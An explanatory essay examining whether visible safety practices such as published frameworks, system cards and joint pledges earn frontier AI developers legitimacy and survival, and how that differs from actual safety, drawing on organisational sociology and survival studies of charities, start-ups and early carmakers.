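# Do visible safety practices win frontier AI developers legitimacy and survival, and how does that differ from being safe?

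## What do legitimacy, visible safety practice and substantive safety mean?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There are only a few, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They publish a good deal about safety, from policies on dangerous capabilities to joint pledges with governments. Sociologists have been asking since the 1970s why organisations adopt practices like these. One of their main answers is that an organisation lasts when the people who control its money, staff and permissions think it is behaving as it should. It is an open question whether that holds for frontier developers, and a further question whether the behaviour that wins approval also prevents harm.

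In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first safety framework, a published policy in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It centered on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became good enough at the biology used in weapons, Anthropic would adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. What did Anthropic gain by publishing this policy, and from whom?

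Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) reviewed what its policy had achieved. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require frontier developers to publish such documents. Anthropic had also hoped that its capability thresholds would produce agreement about the risks and lead governments to help with the hardest safeguards, but it acknowledged that this had largely not happened. In the same announcement, it introduced a version of the policy that dropped the implied promise to pause development if the company could not keep risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after the change.

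Much of this is a company's assessment of its own work, and nobody knows how many of those frameworks and laws would have appeared anyway. Still, competitors responded with imitation, governments with legal recognition, and people who follow the industry with trust, which later declined. None of these responses measures how dangerous Claude is. Anthropic also claims that having to meet its own policy led it to build better filters against content about chemical and biological weapons. If that is right, the same document won approval and changed what the company did, so visible safety shouldn't be defined as the opposite of real safety.

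### Legitimacy

Sociologists call this kind of approval legitimacy. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines it as "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an organisation does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of some "socially constructed system of norms, values, beliefs, and definitions". Much later work repeats this definition.

"Perception or assumption" covers observers who have looked at the organisation and approved, as well as those who never thought to look. "Generalized" means that the judgment must be about the organisation as a whole, so a customer annoyed by one bad chatbot answer has not yet judged the legitimacy of the company behind it.

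*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, defines legitimacy more briefly as the "perceived appropriateness of an organization to a social system", judged by that system's rules, values, norms and definitions. The definition leaves out "desirable" because the word invites confusion with other kinds of esteem. Under either definition, legitimacy depends on observers' perceptions, so a dangerous company can have more of it than a careful one.

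The observers who matter most for an organisation's survival are those who have an interest in its field and control something it needs. Such a group is usually called an audience, though Deephouse and colleagues prefer "source" because "audience" can sound passive. They give an example from forestry, in which the province of British Columbia decided to open its timber only to contractors who could show acceptable safety standards in their own operations and their subcontractors'. The province is an audience, timber is the resource, and the safety standard is part of a code, the theory's term for the rules an audience holds about what a given kind of organisation should be like. A frontier developer's audiences include regulators, investors, employees and customers, and they may disagree.

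Deephouse and colleagues distinguish four states of legitimacy: accepted, proper, debated and illegitimate. They illustrate most of these with food companies. A long-established food company is accepted by shoppers who buy from it without questioning it, and proper to the state inspectors who examine and approve it. After an outbreak of listeria, its legitimacy becomes debated. An organisation is illegitimate when people in the social system think it should reform radically or cease to exist.

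Deephouse and colleagues hold that "accepted" is more secure than "proper", because an organisation that inspectors keep checking can fail the next check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, as an arrangement in which developers design and disclose their own risk practices and government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. A developer that passes such a check becomes "proper" in the eyes of the state, and that status should last only until the next check. Deephouse and colleagues add in a footnote that some prominent organisations may get only a pro forma inspection, in which case official approval reflects habit more than scrutiny.

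Frontier developers' legitimacy currently looks "debated", because different people judge them differently. An office manager who buys an AI subscription the way she buys word processors probably treats the seller as accepted, while a campaigner who wants all frontier training to stop treats it as illegitimate. The theory predicts this debated status for organisations pushing into new territory, and genetically modified food is the standard example. Deephouse and colleagues expect the middle states to be temporary, since people find it easier to settle on yes or no, but they don't say how long these states will last.

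Audiences can also approve of the same thing on different grounds. Suchman distinguishes pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on an audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy, which rests on its values, and cognitive legitimacy, which rests on an organisation being easy to understand and take for granted. Deephouse and colleagues add conformity with regulation as a fourth ground. A safety framework could earn a developer legitimacy on any of these grounds. A bank might like it because it lowers the bank's own risk, and a regulator because the law requires one. Once a dozen companies have frameworks, a developer without one starts to look odd, so having one brings cognitive legitimacy regardless of what it contains.

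### Reputation, status and the right to rule

Deephouse and colleagues distinguish legitimacy from reputation and status. Reputation concerns how favourably people regard an organisation. Status concerns the group it belongs to and the honour membership brings. Legitimacy concerns only whether the organisation is appropriate. In their gambling example, many people who happily buy a state lottery ticket would never bet with an illegal bookmaker, even at much better odds. These customers would still refuse if the bookmaker were prompt, honest and well liked by his regulars.

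The third idea is more confusing because it has the same name. Political philosophers who ask whether a power is legitimate often mean whether its holder has the right to exercise it, whatever people believe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses this sense when it rates the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories as "failing" on legitimacy because they lack democratic authorisation. Officials and executives negotiated the White House commitments of July 2023 without public deliberation or legislation. A sociologist could accept all of this and still find that the commitments raised the companies' standing with the audiences that matter to them.

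The two senses are related, however. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the sociological sense and argues that audiences often judge a question of right, such as who gave a company the power to set rules for everyone else. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. Abiri's cautionary example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Good procedure can make those decisions fairer, but it cannot establish Meta's right to make them. A complaint about rightful authority therefore affects a developer's sociological legitimacy to the extent that some audience holds it.

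### Survival

According to the theory, legitimacy helps organisations survive, which for most organisations means continuing to exist. Scandal sometimes ends a firm, as it ended Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen. More often, as Deephouse and colleagues observe, the company survives but doubts about it linger, as with BP and Exxon.

Survival could mean at least three things for a frontier developer. One is avoiding bankruptcy. Another is staying independent, since an acquired developer may keep its name and offices while its new owner decides what it builds. The most demanding is staying at the frontier, which takes continued legal permission and access to capital, computing power and skilled staff. A company could lose any of these resources or that permission and remain solvent for decades by selling older models.

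Developers themselves reason about survival in this last sense. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's argument for dropping the implied pause: if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, it would fall behind, less responsible companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Bankruptcy is not part of the argument. The argument also reveals a tension between approval and survival that the forestry contractor never faced. A pause might win a developer great moral approval from some audiences but make it lose its place at the frontier, which is a failure to survive on the demanding definition.

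### What outsiders can see

A visible safety practice is anything about safety that people outside the company can observe. There are five main kinds.

- Safety frameworks, described above, now come from many kinds of company; the references of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include ones from Amazon, xAI, the Korean firm NAVER Cloud and G42 of Abu Dhabi.
- Model reports, which developers often call system cards, describe how a particular model might cause harm, how it did on safety tests and what safeguards the developer has added.
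- Outside testing brings in people who do not work for the developer, on the reasoning, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) spells out, that organisations like to present themselves well and an auditor's livelihood depends on being accurate, provided that someone manages the conflicts of interest.
- Joint pledges commit several developers at once, as did the White House commitments and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British government published at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, by the dating in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).
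- Governance structures give someone other than the managers a say, an example being Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which since April 2026 has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

A practice is "visible" if outsiders can see it, whether or not it is sincere. Some visible practices take little effort. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has released an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) into the public domain. It is written from the point of view of a hypothetical developer and includes placeholder sections. This helps a company that wants to do the job properly and lacks an example to follow, but it is equally useful to one that wants only the document. The existence of a framework is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about the company that published it.

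Practices that take substantial resources can also be visible. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish symbolic management, which changes what an organisation's acts appear to mean, from substantive management, which changes its goals, structures or processes. They say substantive management is arguably the more important source of legitimacy, though researchers have mostly studied words because words are easier to collect. Early car makers, for example, won acceptance by finishing endurance races, which impressed audiences and showed that the cars worked.

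### Substantive safety

Substantive safety is a low actual probability that a developer's systems will cause serious harm. It depends on the systems and on how people use, guard and monitor them, not on whether an audience is watching.

Nobody can measure this probability directly, and a clean record does not reveal it. Suppose a developer's systems carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, which almost anyone would call intolerable. The developer would still have about an 86 per cent chance of getting through three years without one, and throughout that time it would look just like a safe company.

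Even the developer may not know how safe its models are. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

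Other dangerous industries use safety cases for this. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The AI industry still has no agreed way to show that a frontier model is safe.

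Substantive safety, as defined here, concerns one developer's own systems. Anthropic's case for dropping the pause concerned the total risk from all developers, which might rise if a careful company fell behind. A company could in principle make the world safer while making its own models riskier, so an argument that total risk fell should not count as evidence that the company's own models became no riskier.

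### Two gaps

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) describes two ways a company with admirable policies might fail to be safe, both of which sociologists call decoupling.

Suppose an office handbook requires a fire drill every spring, but the office has never held one. This is a policy–practice gap, because the office doesn't do what its policy says. If it adopted the rule mainly to be seen to have it, sociologists call this symbolic compliance. Now suppose the office does hold the drill every spring, but staff leave by the main staircase, which would be the first part of the building to fill with smoke in a real fire. This is a means–ends gap, because the office does everything the handbook asks but its staff are no safer.

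Bromley and Powell think the means–ends gap has become the more common and consequential of the two. As *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) explains their argument, pressure for transparency has made an unimplemented policy look like a moral failing, so organisations implement their policies, and gaps arise instead between policies and their goals, where results are hard to measure. Ali, Christin and colleagues considered AI ethics a good candidate for this kind of gap. Their 25 interviews, mostly with people who did ethics work at technology companies, found both kinds of problem. Product launches took priority over ethical concerns, and avoided harm was hard to quantify.

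Schnyder (2018), in *Investigating New Types of "Decoupling"*, criticizes Bromley and Powell for not settling what the "ends" are, which might be a change in conduct, an economic result or general effectiveness. Schnyder's study of shareholder protection in four European countries found policy–practice gaps but no means–ends gap, so the newer idea does not fit every case. For frontier developers, the end can be specified as a lower probability of serious harm, but this is much harder to measure than anything in a company's accounts.

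Neither gap proves bad faith. Critics speak of "ethics washing" or "safety-washing" when they think a company is only trying to look good, and sometimes they will be right. But *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) points out that structural and cultural barriers inside organisations also keep principles from reaching daily practice. A means–ends gap can also arise when the people carrying out a practice fully believe in it.

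Bromley and Powell also expect organisations with a means–ends gap to keep reforming, continually adjusting activities whose results they cannot see. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, less than three years after the first version. These frequent revisions fit the prediction, but they fit equally well with a company learning about a technology that changes every few months.

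The content of the policy is more informative. It called for stricter safeguards once models might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic switched those safeguards on in May 2025. By the company's own account, practice followed policy on this point. Whether the filters make an attack less likely is a question about means and ends. The answer depends partly on how much help the models would give without them, which the laboratory trial did not settle.

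## How is audience approval supposed to keep an organisation alive?

Most of the people whose approval a frontier developer needs will never find out whether its safeguards work. A hospital that buys access to a model does not inspect the filters. Its managers assume that a company of that kind has working safeguards until they hear otherwise.

A small group of organisational sociologists has built a formal theory around assumptions like this one. Pólos, Hannan and Carroll (2000), in *Foundations of a Theory of Social Forms*, gave its core in a working paper, which they published as a journal article in 2002. Hsu and Hannan (2005), in *Identities, Genres, and Organizational Forms*, put it into plainer words, and Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2007), in *Logics of Organization Theory*, expanded it to book length. In outline it goes like this:

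1. An audience holds a code for organisations of a certain kind.
2. An organisation meets the code for a while, and the audience comes to assume, by default, that it still does.
3. The audience sees the organisation break the code, and its approval drops sharply.
4. The audience controls something the organisation needs, and withholds it.

An organisation that never reaches step 3 keeps its supplies and carries on.

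### Whose rules are they?

Pólos and colleagues chose the word "code" because it can mean a set of signals, as in a genetic code, or a set of rules, as in a penal code. People use a social code as signals to recognise what sort of organisation they are looking at, and as rules to judge whether it is behaving as that sort should.

Hsu and Hannan use the example of French restaurants, which Rao and colleagues studied by interviewing critics, culinary school teachers and leading chefs. Under the code of classical cuisine, a restaurant had a very long menu and its chef worked in the background as the owner's employee. Under that of nouvelle cuisine, the menu was short and the chef had the central role. A chef can choose which menu to offer but not how critics will judge it.

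The code belongs to whoever is judging the company, which is easy to forget with AI companies because they publish so many rules of their own. A company's safety framework may have little in common with the code. The framework might run to dozens of pages on biological weapons, while a bank's purchasing department expects only that the supplier has a framework, has had no scandals and will keep the bank's data private. Employees may expect a developer to let its safety researchers speak freely, although no published policy promises this, and be outraged when it doesn't.

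Reading a company's documents is therefore a poor way to learn what its audiences will punish, especially since most social codes are unwritten. Pólos and colleagues suggest finding an organisation that has followed a suspected rule for some time and seeing what happens when it stops. If its approval falls sharply, the rule was a social code. An organisation that never followed the rule isn't evidence either way, because it may be following another code the researcher doesn't know about.

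Pólos and colleagues define an enforced code as one whose perceived violation causes a sharp drop in approval. Their first theorem, that violating an identity made up of such codes causes a sharp drop in approval, follows almost directly from this definition. If a company openly breaks a promise and nobody minds, a defender of the theory can always reply that the promise was never a code. A fair test on frontier developers needs evidence from before the breach that the audience held developers to the rule, such as a clause in a contract or the reasons employees gave for joining.

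### How a rule becomes an assumption

Hsu and Hannan describe an initial screening stage in which candidates have to show the audience that they belong. For example, investors and recruits thought more highly of a young biotechnology firm if it had notable molecular biologists on its advisory board, and an investment bank was accepted as one once other investment banks would do deals with it. After admission, the audience keeps the same standard but stops actively checking, and assumes that the member still complies unless it learns otherwise.

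An audience has little choice but to rely on default assumptions, since nobody can watch an organisation all the time. Pólos, Hannan and Hsu (2009), in *Modal Constructions in Sociological Arguments*, treat the impossibility of continuous scrutiny as an axiom. Someone who reads a developer's model report in March has seen nothing of what the developer does in April, so they fall back on a default assumption about it.

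Hsu, Hannan and Pólos (2009), in *Typecasting and Legitimation*, restate a measure from the 2007 book of how much an audience takes for granted. Suppose it expects *I* features of a given kind of organisation and checks only *J* of them before assuming the rest. Then

g = (I − J) / I

A hospital buyer might have ten expectations of an AI developer. She checks that it has published a safety framework and that outsiders have tested the model, and assumes it meets the other eight, so her g is 0.8. A buyer who checks all ten has a g of 0, and one who checks none because the developer is called a "leading AI lab" has a g of 1. The measure is crude because it counts every expectation equally, and the buyer presumably cares about some more than others.

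Even so, the theory implies that the more legitimate frontier developers become, the less people check them, because a kind of organisation is legitimate to the extent that audiences rely on default assumptions about it. The shoppers in Deephouse and colleagues' example, who buy from an old food company without thinking about it, are close to a g of 1.

It also matters which two features the buyer checks. The buyer will tend to check those that are easy to see, and a published framework is much easier to see than a training run that continued when it should have stopped.

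### The breach nobody sees

The formal theory keeps track of two things about each code. One is perception: the audience sees the organisation meeting the code, sees it failing, or sees neither. The other is whether the code is a default for that organisation. Postulate 1 connects them. If a code is a default and the audience perceives no failure, this is "just as good as if the satisfaction had been perceived". In symbols, with the letters simplified:

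D(o, c, t) ∧ ¬P¬S(o, c, t) → PS(o, c, t)

D(o, c, t) means that code *c* is a default for organisation *o* in period *t*. PS means that the audience perceives the organisation as satisfying the code, and P¬S means that it perceives the organisation as not satisfying it. The first ¬ negates all of P¬S, so the left-hand side means that the code is a default and the audience does not perceive the organisation as failing to satisfy it. Under the postulate, this implies that the audience perceives the organisation as satisfying the code.

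A developer might promise to have outsiders test every model before release, then quietly skip the test for one of them. Because of the default, an audience that has heard nothing will believe the company ran the test, instead of having no view.

The definition of a violation also depends on what the audience perceives. An organisation violates a code when the code is a default for it and the audience perceives a failure after previously perceiving none. By this definition, a secret breach is not a violation.

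Pólos and colleagues leave out whether the organisation actually keeps the code. They mention in a footnote that one could add a third kind of truth, about whether an entity really obeys, and that it might prove useful in some applications, but they don't need it. This was reasonable, because they wanted to explain how people come to recognise microbreweries or craft unions as distinct kinds of organisation, and for that it is enough to know what people think they see.

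The omission matters a great deal for safety, because the theory can't distinguish a developer that ran the test from one that skipped it, as long as no one finds out. Both have the same approval, access to capital and prospects. Nobody can use the theory to argue that well-regarded developers are safe, because it doesn't include whether they are. Adding the third kind of truth would only partly fix this, since the theory would then account for a policy–practice gap but not a means–ends gap.

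Innocent companies can suffer from this too. In their 2009 logic, Pólos and colleagues allow perceptions to be false, and call the opposite assumption "ludicrous". If a newspaper wrongly reports that a developer broke its promise, and people believe it, the developer loses as much as a guilty one, at least until someone corrects the story. The 2009 paper also replaces Postulate 1 with a theorem that an audience believes what it takes for granted if it perceives nothing against it, though the belief may still be false. Belief is the more natural term here, since nobody literally sees a test that never took place.

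### From disapproval to lost resources

According to the theory, approval falls suddenly rather than gradually when an audience does see a breach. An audience can approve of an organisation without liking it, just as a critic who sees little value in a genre can still tell whether a work follows its conventions.

Approval affects survival only through resources, and this is the least developed part of the argument. Pólos and colleagues require only that the people who control valued resources use codes in granting and withholding them. They don't specify who enforces the codes, or how. One study they cite suggests how this can happen. Zuckerman found that stock-market analysts, who specialise by industry, were less likely to cover firms that fitted none of their categories. Those firms became less attractive to investors and their returns suffered, without anyone having to be angry with them.

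Whether an organisation survives losing an audience's approval presumably depends on whether it can get the resources that audience provided somewhere else. A thousand angry users on free accounts may matter less than one angry supplier of computing power. Hsu and Hannan cite evidence, including a Stanford study of start-ups, that organisations which change an established identity are more likely to fail, though several studies of organisational change found the reverse.

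### When audiences disagree

A frontier developer's audiences may hold different defaults for it. Hsu and Hannan call the degree of agreement among audiences "institutional consolidation". When consolidation is complete, everyone holds the same code, and Hsu and Hannan expect audiences to devalue an organisation particularly sharply for violating it. When consolidation is low, the organisation faces conflicting demands and its managers have trouble working out what to do. Pólos and colleagues call identities under such demands "fragile", but set the complication aside.

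Conflicting expectations can occasionally be useful. Hsu and Hannan describe a study by Padgett and Ansell of Cosimo de' Medici in Renaissance Florence. According to the study, having different identities for different people kept his options open when his adversaries tried to narrow them. Hsu and Hannan regard him as an exception, and think that the difficulty of managing several identities usually outweighs the advantage. A developer that is a safety laboratory to its staff, a growth company to its investors and a national asset to officials could benefit from these identities or struggle to manage them.

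The same act can also raise an organisation's standing with one group and lower it with another. When Marcel Duchamp signed a urinal and exhibited it, much of the public thought anyone could have done it, while artists admired and imitated the work. If a developer paused training for six months, its safety staff might see this as integrity, while shareholders who thought they were investing in the leader of a race might see it as mismanagement.

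Hsu and Hannan conjecture that high-status organisations can get away with bending the general rules for their kind, but face harsher penalties for breaking the rules that people associate with them in particular. They also argue that generalists have more freedom than specialists. Accenture, which advises on almost everything, could move into a new area of consulting at less risk to its standing than Mercer, which concentrates on human resources. If these ideas carry over to AI, a developer known for safety should lose more standing by breaking a safety pledge than a developer inside a company that also sells advertising and phones.

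### Myth and ceremony

Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) offers an explanation for why an organisation's conduct would drift from its code and why so few people would notice. They argued that many of the departments, job titles and written policies of modern organisations exist because society expects them. They called these expectations myths, meaning widely shared beliefs that some structure is the rational way to reach a goal, which people hold without checking the results. An organisation that adopts the structure gains legitimacy and resources, and improves its chances of survival, whether or not the structure works.

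Safety is one of their examples. Once laws, professions and public opinion backed safety, organisations needed formal safety rules and safety departments. They also needed No Smoking signs, "regardless of their enforcement", because a building without them invited charges of negligence and the state might even close it.

However, general rules often fit a particular job badly, and following them exactly takes time and money. Organisations cope by decoupling policy from practice. Managers delegate to professionals, leave goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore their own cure rates.

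Meyer and Rowan predict that such organisations will keep inspection to a minimum, and argue that outsiders will help them do so. An inspection implies that somebody might be incompetent or acting in bad faith, which is awkward for everyone, so accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies tend to take credentials at face value. This audience often prefers not to look for breaches, whereas the audience in the formal theory misses them because nobody can watch all the time.

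Frontier developers seem to sit at both ends of a scale that Meyer and Rowan describe. At one end are producers such as carmakers, whose output buyers and governments can easily inspect and reject, and who succeed by being efficient. At the other are organisations such as schools, whose output is hard to appraise and who depend on public confidence. Anyone can find out in an afternoon whether a developer's model writes good code, but hardly anyone can find out whether it would make a biological attack more likely. If Meyer and Rowan are right, we would expect developers to manage coding tightly and to surround safety with a good deal of ceremony.

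Meyer and Rowan call the confidence that ceremony produces "in no way fraudulent", because people who have publicly committed themselves to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. A safety team that a company set up for show could still end up full of people who take safety seriously. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall.

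Organisations also help write the rules they are judged by. Meyer and Rowan observe that car makers tried to shape both public opinion and the law on what counted as a satisfactory car. Anthropic had a broadly similar aim for its framework, which it hoped competitors and lawmakers would adopt.

### A pledge to pause

A hypothetical developer announces in year one that it will pause training if a model passes a stated danger threshold. At this point, it has not broken this promise. Regulators and journalists read the document and ask who will run the tests. Some engineers take jobs at the company because of the promise.

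In year two a model crosses the threshold. The developer stops for three months, publishes the result and adds safeguards. Its audiences have seen it accept a delay to keep its pledge, so they begin to assume that it pauses when it should, and they ask less about who runs the tests.

In year three, a larger model crosses the threshold while a competitor is about to release something better. The developer keeps training and tells no one, so the danger rises. By Postulate 1, outsiders still consider the developer compliant, so it can borrow, hire and sell as easily as if it had stopped. It may do better, since it has a stronger model to sell.

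The engineers who ran the test know about the breach, though, and Pólos and colleagues treat insiders as evaluators too. The engineers' approval falls in year three. A few of them leave, and in year four one of them talks to a reporter.

Outsiders now learn of the breach, so for them the violation happens in year four, although the training run ended long before. Approval drops at once. A regulator who had relied on the company's word demands inspections, a large customer decides not to renew, and job candidates turn down offers. The model is no more dangerous than it was the day before the story appeared, and any harm it might do could already have happened during the year when everybody approved.

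Suppose instead that the developer publicly rewrites the pledge in year three. It replaces the pause with a promise to publish risk reports, explains why, and continues training. It never departs from its current policy, so one might expect it to face no penalty.

Pólos and colleagues argue that abandoning a long-standing tradition for a currently fashionable design should harm an organisation, even if the switch leaves it out of line with both codes only very briefly, because its evaluators had come to expect it to follow the old code by default. Meyer and Rowan similarly argue that an organisation undermines its own legitimacy when it openly admits that its structure doesn't suit its work, and that promising reform makes its present arrangements look illegitimate.

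The developer might still keep its audiences' approval. If no model had come near the threshold in year two, nobody would have seen the developer pause, and the pledge might never have become a default. Or its audiences may have held a looser code, such as "have a serious policy and tell us when you change it", which an open revision satisfies. Anthropic's decision to drop its implied pause raises the same question of what people understood the promise to be.

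An audience that punishes candour and seldom checks for secret breaches makes concealment more attractive. Suppose a developer loses *R* in approval if it openly revises a pledge and *E* if it breaches the pledge in secret and is exposed, and let *p* be the chance of exposure. If it cared only about approval, it would choose secrecy whenever *p* × *E* is less than *R*. If *E* is 10 and *R* is 4, for example, it would choose secrecy as long as the chance of exposure is below 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the theory supplies none. The theory also doesn't settle whether *E* is larger than *R*, though exposure presumably adds a breach of honesty to the breach of the pledge.

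Codes can also lapse. Pólos and colleagues observe that people stop enforcing a code when no organisation has been subject to it for long enough, as happened with the code for pharaohs. If every developer dropped its pause pledge, a newcomer some years later might not be penalised for lacking one. But a code can take a long time to lapse. The brewery remained a recognised kind of American business through Prohibition, when the count of brewers was zero for more than a decade.

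### Four predictions

For frontier developers, the theory leads to four predictions, and evidence could count against each of them.

1. **Unseen breaches cost nothing.** A developer that secretly breaks a safety promise should raise money, hire and sell as easily as one that keeps it. The prediction fails if an audience's approval follows what developers really do before anyone in that audience has found out.
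2. **Seen breaches cost sharply.** This applies only where the audience had come to take the promise for granted, and there has to be evidence of that from before the breach. A shrug, or a slow decline that began earlier, would count against it.
3. **Openly revising a code that a developer has kept also costs approval.** The loss should appear even if the new policy is respectable and the developer follows it from the first day.
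4. **Penalties are larger when audiences agree.** A breach that dismays regulators, staff and customers alike should hurt a developer more than one that dismays its staff and pleases its investors.

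## Does approval prolong survival in other industries, and must it be earned?

None of the leading frontier developers has gone out of business, so we can't tell from their record whether approval keeps them in business. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and over the past forty years researchers have counted closures among charities, nurseries, start-ups and early carmakers.

Researchers usually list the organisations of one kind in one place, follow them for a decade or more, and record which had some sign of outside approval and which closed. They then compare the two groups' hazard, the rate at which organisations still open at a given moment close. It is hard to know whether the approved organisations were like the others in everything except the approval.

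### Charities and nurseries

New organisations die more often than old ones. This might be because their staff are still learning to work together, or because outsiders don't yet trust them. *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness* (Singh, Tucker and House, 1986) compared these explanations using voluntary social service organisations in Toronto. It measured outside support by whether an organisation was listed in the community directory, whether it had a charitable registration number, and how large its board was at founding, since a larger board presumably means more respectable people publicly backing the organisation. All three were associated with significantly lower death rates. Most internal changes made no difference, but organisations that replaced their chief executive also died less often.

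However, registration also lets a Canadian charity give its donors tax receipts, which would bring in money even if nobody thought better of the charity for being registered. Charities that register may also be better run than those that never apply.

Baum and Oliver (1991) found something similar among childcare organisations in metropolitan Toronto between 1971 and 1987. Those with formal ties to government or community bodies were significantly more likely to survive, and their advantage grew as competition intensified. A tie could be an agreement with the city to take subsidised children, or a shared building with a church. Again, the ties bring resources as well as approval. A nursery with a cheap room in a church hall should outlast one that pays commercial rent, even if the tie doesn't improve parents' opinion of it.

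However, Baum and Oliver also found that the benefit of a tie depended on how legitimate outsiders considered it, which would be hard to explain if cheap rent were the only benefit. According to the theory, approval also works by bringing in resources, so evidence that resources play a role doesn't refute it. But these studies can't separate the value of an endorsement from the value of the resources that come with it. The same problem would arise with a cloud company that invests in a frontier developer and supplies its chips, because the investment is an endorsement and the chips are useful without one.

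### Start-ups that changed their employment model

The Stanford study of start-ups bears more directly on the theory's central claim, that breaking a code harms a company. Researchers asked the founders and current chief executives of young Silicon Valley technology companies what model they had in mind for employing people. Some founders wanted to hire stars and leave them alone. Others wanted a family-like company that people would love and stay in, or a place where engineers did interesting work and kept one another in line. In about half of the companies, the chief executive's model differed from the founder's. One of the most common changes was from the engineering model to a bureaucratic one, with formal procedures and job descriptions.

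The researchers then tracked the companies until June 2001. Of the 154 in the survival analysis, 28 failed. Hsu and Hannan report that companies that had changed their employment model failed at about three times the rate of those that hadn't. Hiring an outsider as chief executive made no measurable difference if the model stayed the same, although only 18 companies were in that group. Among the companies that later went public, those that had changed their model grew in value about 5 per cent a month more slowly. Compounded over three years, that difference would leave one company worth nearly six times as much as another that started at the same value, which seems a large effect to infer from 42 companies during the dot-com boom and bust.

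Hsu and Hannan interpret the result as a penalty for breaking a code that employees held, since engineers had joined on an understanding that the companies later changed. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) found that changing the model increased staff turnover, which hurt the companies. The longest-serving employees were especially likely to leave, which fits the theory well because they'd had the most time to take the old model for granted.

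Trouble at a company could explain both a change in how it treats staff and its later failure. But the researchers recorded these changes before the failures happened, and accounting for layoffs and other upheavals did not weaken the link between the changes and employee turnover. On the day companies went public, investors also valued those that had changed about as highly as those that hadn't, so the changed companies were presumably not in visibly worse shape. These checks would miss trouble that neither investors nor researchers could see.

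The measurement is also a bit imprecise. It relies on founders' memories, and where a founder and a later chief executive described the company differently, some of the apparent change may only reflect their different ways of talking. But such noise normally makes an effect harder to detect rather than creating a false one.

Of the evidence on survival, this study is the most relevant to the prediction that companies lose approval when they openly revise a code. The companies in it seem to have been harmed by adopting arrangements that many respectable firms use, even though none was caught cheating. However, a developer that revises its safety framework might lose much less, because a framework closely affects a few teams and hardly affects most staff, while an employment model affects every employee every day.

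### Winning races, or just entering them

In the 1890s most people thought of the car as a dangerous toy for the rich. Buyers had no consumer magazines or official ratings to tell them which makes were good, but they did have the results of reliability and speed contests. In *The Social Construction of Reputation*, Rao (1994) treated victories in these contests as credentials and asked whether they helped American carmakers survive between 1895 and 1912. Companies that had won more contests were less likely to fail, which suggests that winning helped. The study became standard evidence that reputation, as well as product quality, helps firms survive.

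Goldfarb, Zavyalova and Pillai (2018), in *Did victories in certification contests affect the survival of organizations*, rebuilt the data and again found that winning predicted survival, even with further controls. But coming second or third also predicted survival, as did just taking part. The data were too limited to show whether winning mattered more than taking part.

*Early Auto Racing And Firm Survival* (Maryland Smith Research, 2018) includes one dataset of 1,176 carmakers. Their median life was two years, and 72 per cent failed during the study period. Among those that raced, the median was 4.5 years and 35 per cent failed. This raw gap probably exaggerates any effect racing had, because some companies failed before they had a chance to race.

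The finding about participation can be read in two ways. Rice Business' *Winning Isn't Everything* presents it as evidence that carmakers gained legitimacy by entering contests as well as by winning them. On this reading, entering was enough to mark a firm as a serious carmaker. If so, a frontier developer might gain most of the available approval by signing a joint pledge or submitting to an outside test, almost regardless of how it performed. Goldfarb's alternative, which he calls a "mundane explanation," is that more capable firms were more likely both to enter races and to survive.

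Two other results make it more plausible that the effect came from good engineering rather than reputation. If contests mattered because they reassured people who couldn't judge a car for themselves, victories should have helped most when uncertainty was greatest, and should have helped new companies more than firms that had entered car making from another business. Neither Rao nor Goldfarb and colleagues found support for the first prediction, and Rao found no evidence for the second.

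### Good organisations may simply last longer

The same objection applies to all of these studies, though more strongly to some than others. Better organisations could be more likely both to win approval and to survive, without either causing the other.

An invented example with 200 carmakers, half of them good and half poor, shows how large this effect can be. Whether or not they race, 80 per cent of the good firms survive and 40 per cent of the poor ones do. The good firms are keener to race, so 70 of them enter, against 20 of the poor ones. Of the 90 firms that raced, 64 survive, or 71 per cent. Of the 110 that did not, 56 survive, or 51 per cent. Racing appears to raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, even though it has no effect.

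Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing firms of the same age, size and industry, but they can only adjust for what they have measured. Nobody has a good measure of how well built a car was in 1903 or how well run a Toronto charity was in 1975.

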